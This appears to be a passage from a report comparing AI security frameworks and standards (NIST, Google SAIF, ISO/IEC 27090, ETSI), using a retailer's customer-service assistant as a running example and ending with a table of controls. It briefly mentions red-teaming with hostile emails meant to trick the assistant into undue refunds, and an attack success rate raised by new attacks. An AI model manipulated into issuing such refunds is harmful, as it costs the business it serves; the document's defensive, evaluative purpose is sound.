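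NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft, applies the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence. Only the first matters much for the retailer's assistant, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists customer service among the uses it covers. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. It held a working session on the profile's usability in May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses the new official name, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

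NIST's control overlays could become the most practical of the three. A control overlay is a fully specified set of security controls with supporting guidance, adapted from a general catalogue for a particular use. According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST started the project after feedback at a workshop and wants the result to be "implementation-focused". The planned overlays cover language model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

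The retailer would want the overlays for assistants and single agents, but NIST hasn't released either. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline on predictive AI from January 2026. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is built around 15 risks. Batzolis and colleagues note that it separates companies that create models from those that use them, and that version 2.0 adds concerns about agents. Dividing the advice by role should help the retailer quickly find the advice that applies to it. However, SAIF has no stage for retiring a system.

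The newest document is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each describing the attack, the harm it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. ISO27001security objects that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. If so, it would have helped little with Mrs Price's door code, which a careless driver may have put in the delivery note.

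| Document | Stage covered | Audience | Level of detail | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Design | Developers and buyers | Specific development practices | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile (NIST) | Both | Organisations that use AI or face attackers who do | Outcomes and priorities | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlays (NIST) | Both | Users and developers, by type of system | Specific controls, once finished | Concept paper and one outline |
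| Google SAIF | Both, except retirement | Companies that create or use models | 15 risks, matched to parts of a system | Version 2.0 released |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Both | Organisations that develop or use AI | About a page for each attack | Published |

### What the comparative studies found

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on threats to multi-agent systems. They started with about 1,700 candidate threats from a generative AI model and organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. They then scored each framework on every item, using a three-point scale.

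OWASP's project on agent security ranked first overall and for the design phase, while a toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation. An organisation that used only the OWASP project might therefore get weaker help once it started building. Coverage was worst for non-determinism, where an agent can act differently in the same circumstances. It scored 1.231 on average, when the researchers had expected at least 2. Data leakage averaged 1.340, and five threats had no coverage in any framework.

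The scale may explain why OWASP's project scored 65.3% even though no framework covered most of any category. If scores ran from 1 to 3 and the percentage was the average divided by three, 65.3% would mean an average of about 1.96, just below the midpoint of 2. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

A high score also wouldn't prove that a framework is practical, because the framework could mention all 193 threats without explaining what to do about them. The researchers deliberately left out risks already documented for single models, so their ranking is a poor guide for the retailer's assistant.

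Batzolis and colleagues compared their own life-cycle model with 12 earlier frameworks and studies. They identified four gaps in the existing work:

- Stages are too broad. For example, some frameworks combine training on example answers with training on people's preferences, although different people could poison each.
- Security tasks such as signing models and red teaming have no clear place in the life cycle.
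- No framework combines the whole life cycle with support for both governance and daily operation.
- Governance rules lack clear links to the stages where they apply.

Of the 12 documents, only ETSI's standard and a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covered a system's whole life. The researchers based their conclusion that governance evidence is mostly about deployment on 33 rules from NIST, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. They assigned each rule to a stage of a system's life. Ten of the 11 rules about data and model building concern decisions, such as which data to use, while all 22 rules for later stages call for evidence, such as documents and logs.

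Batzolis and colleagues studied documents rather than how organisations use them, and they accept that other analysts might place some rules differently. Their own model has 32 stages, 12 operational functions and nine governance categories. That makes 53 places to ask about security, which they recognise is a lot. An organisation can start with four layers (data, model, distribution and application) and the three points where responsibility passes from one to the next.

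In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do more than the others to specify who does what. They define eight roles, from a business stakeholder who sets the security strategy to an engineer who runs security tests and handles incidents, and list what each person needs to know. They applied their framework to a pedestrian detection system, tested it against several attacks, and found trade-offs between security and performance. A pedestrian detector that resists attacks but responds too slowly could still be dangerous, yet guidelines seldom help people weigh security against performance.

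The researchers' case study comes closest to a practical trial, but they tested their own framework on only one system. If the retailer has only one or two engineers, each would have to take on several of the eight roles.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also compares existing frameworks and then presents a new one to fill the gaps. Cisco, Zhang and colleagues, and Batzolis and colleagues all had a reason to find gaps, because each was proposing a new framework. Their proposals also add to the number of frameworks that readers have to compare.

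### Vague, overlapping and untested

The complaint about vagueness is justified for ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls the standard "robust, practical, and future-proof" and credits wide collaboration, including consultation through national standards bodies in over 30 countries. Consultation can show that many organisations accept the wording, but not that a business can put it into practice.

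A better defence of broad wording is that precise rules age quickly. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* notes that work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Any list of attacks fixed then would have been badly out of date by publication four years later. A fixed test can lose its value even faster. When CAISI and its UK counterpart wrote new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

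A baseline also has to fit systems that can tolerate very different failure rates. The retailer can accept three bad refunds in 300 attempts, but a hospital couldn't accept dangerous advice at that rate.

This is a good argument against putting one pass mark in a standard, but not against making each operator choose its own. ETSI could require operators to record, before testing, which attacks they will try and what result would stop deployment. That rule wouldn't go out of date when attackers changed their methods, and it would suit the hospital as well as the shop. Some operators would choose a lenient threshold, but they would have to defend it to an assessor or a customer. ETSI currently requires operators to choose controls in line with their risk tolerance, but not to state it in a form anyone could check (5.1.3-1.3).

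Overlap is a smaller problem that mostly wastes time. The retailer will find prompt injection covered in ETSI's guide, OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS and ISO/IEC 27090, and will find several names for the same parties, such as "developer", "provider" and "model creator". ETSI has mapped its requirements to NIST's profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines, so a company that follows one document can see how much of another it already meets. The mapping to NIST's profile may need revision because the profile is still a draft.

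When several bodies recommend the same measure, such as least privilege, their agreement is some evidence that the advice is good. It would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but they borrow from one another, and ETSI based its standard largely on the 2023 guidelines.

The complaint that the guidelines are untested is the hardest to answer. The surveys asked organisations about their practices, and most of the comparative studies examined the content of documents. None of them shows that companies following a guideline suffer fewer successful attacks.

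A trial that directly measured security incidents would have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies have an AI security incident each year and a guideline halves that rate. Researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper trial would give 20 small teams the same assistant to secure, give ten of them ETSI's guide, and have the same testers attack all 20. Researchers could learn within weeks whether the guide changes what people build, although they wouldn't be measuring incidents in real companies.

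### What a small organisation can use today

A small organisation can take its duties from ETSI's standard, its methods from the guide and its list of attacks from OWASP, all of which are free. It can wait for NIST to finish its profile and overlays before using them, and buy ISO/IEC 27090 if a customer asks for it or if it wants more detail on a particular attack.

ETSI promised an implementation guide for small and medium-sized enterprises when it published the original specification, and the guide includes some sensible lighter options. A small team doesn't need a formal risk management framework if it writes down on its wiki how it assesses risks. Coding standards, code reviews and mentoring can replace a course in secure coding. For a chatbot, the guide recommends keeping the system prompt under version control, which takes almost no effort and makes changes easy to trace.

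The organisation then has to supply the evidence and the limits itself. The retailer could start with five provisions, using thresholds that suit its own risks:

| ETSI provision | Who acts | What they do | Evidence | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions (5.1.2-6) | IT manager | Compares the assistant's live permissions with the approved list each month | Dated export from the live system | No unapproved permissions |
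| Withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2) | Lead engineer | Sends 300 hostile emails before each new model version goes live | Test report with the model version and the emails | At most three undue refunds, none above the limit |
| Incident plan (5.2.2-5) | Customer service manager | Has the clerk on duty stop the assistant | Drill record and a test email that gets no response | Five minutes |
| Recovery (5.2.1-3.1) | Lead engineer | Restores the saved version on the test copy twice a year | Results of the release tests on the restored copy | Same working day |
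| Logging (5.4.2-1) | An engineer who didn't build the assistant | Explains a six-week-old refund from the logs | Written explanation with the matching log entries | One hour |

If the retailer has time for only one row this month, it should choose permissions. The comparison needs no AI expertise, and removing an unnecessary permission limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet.
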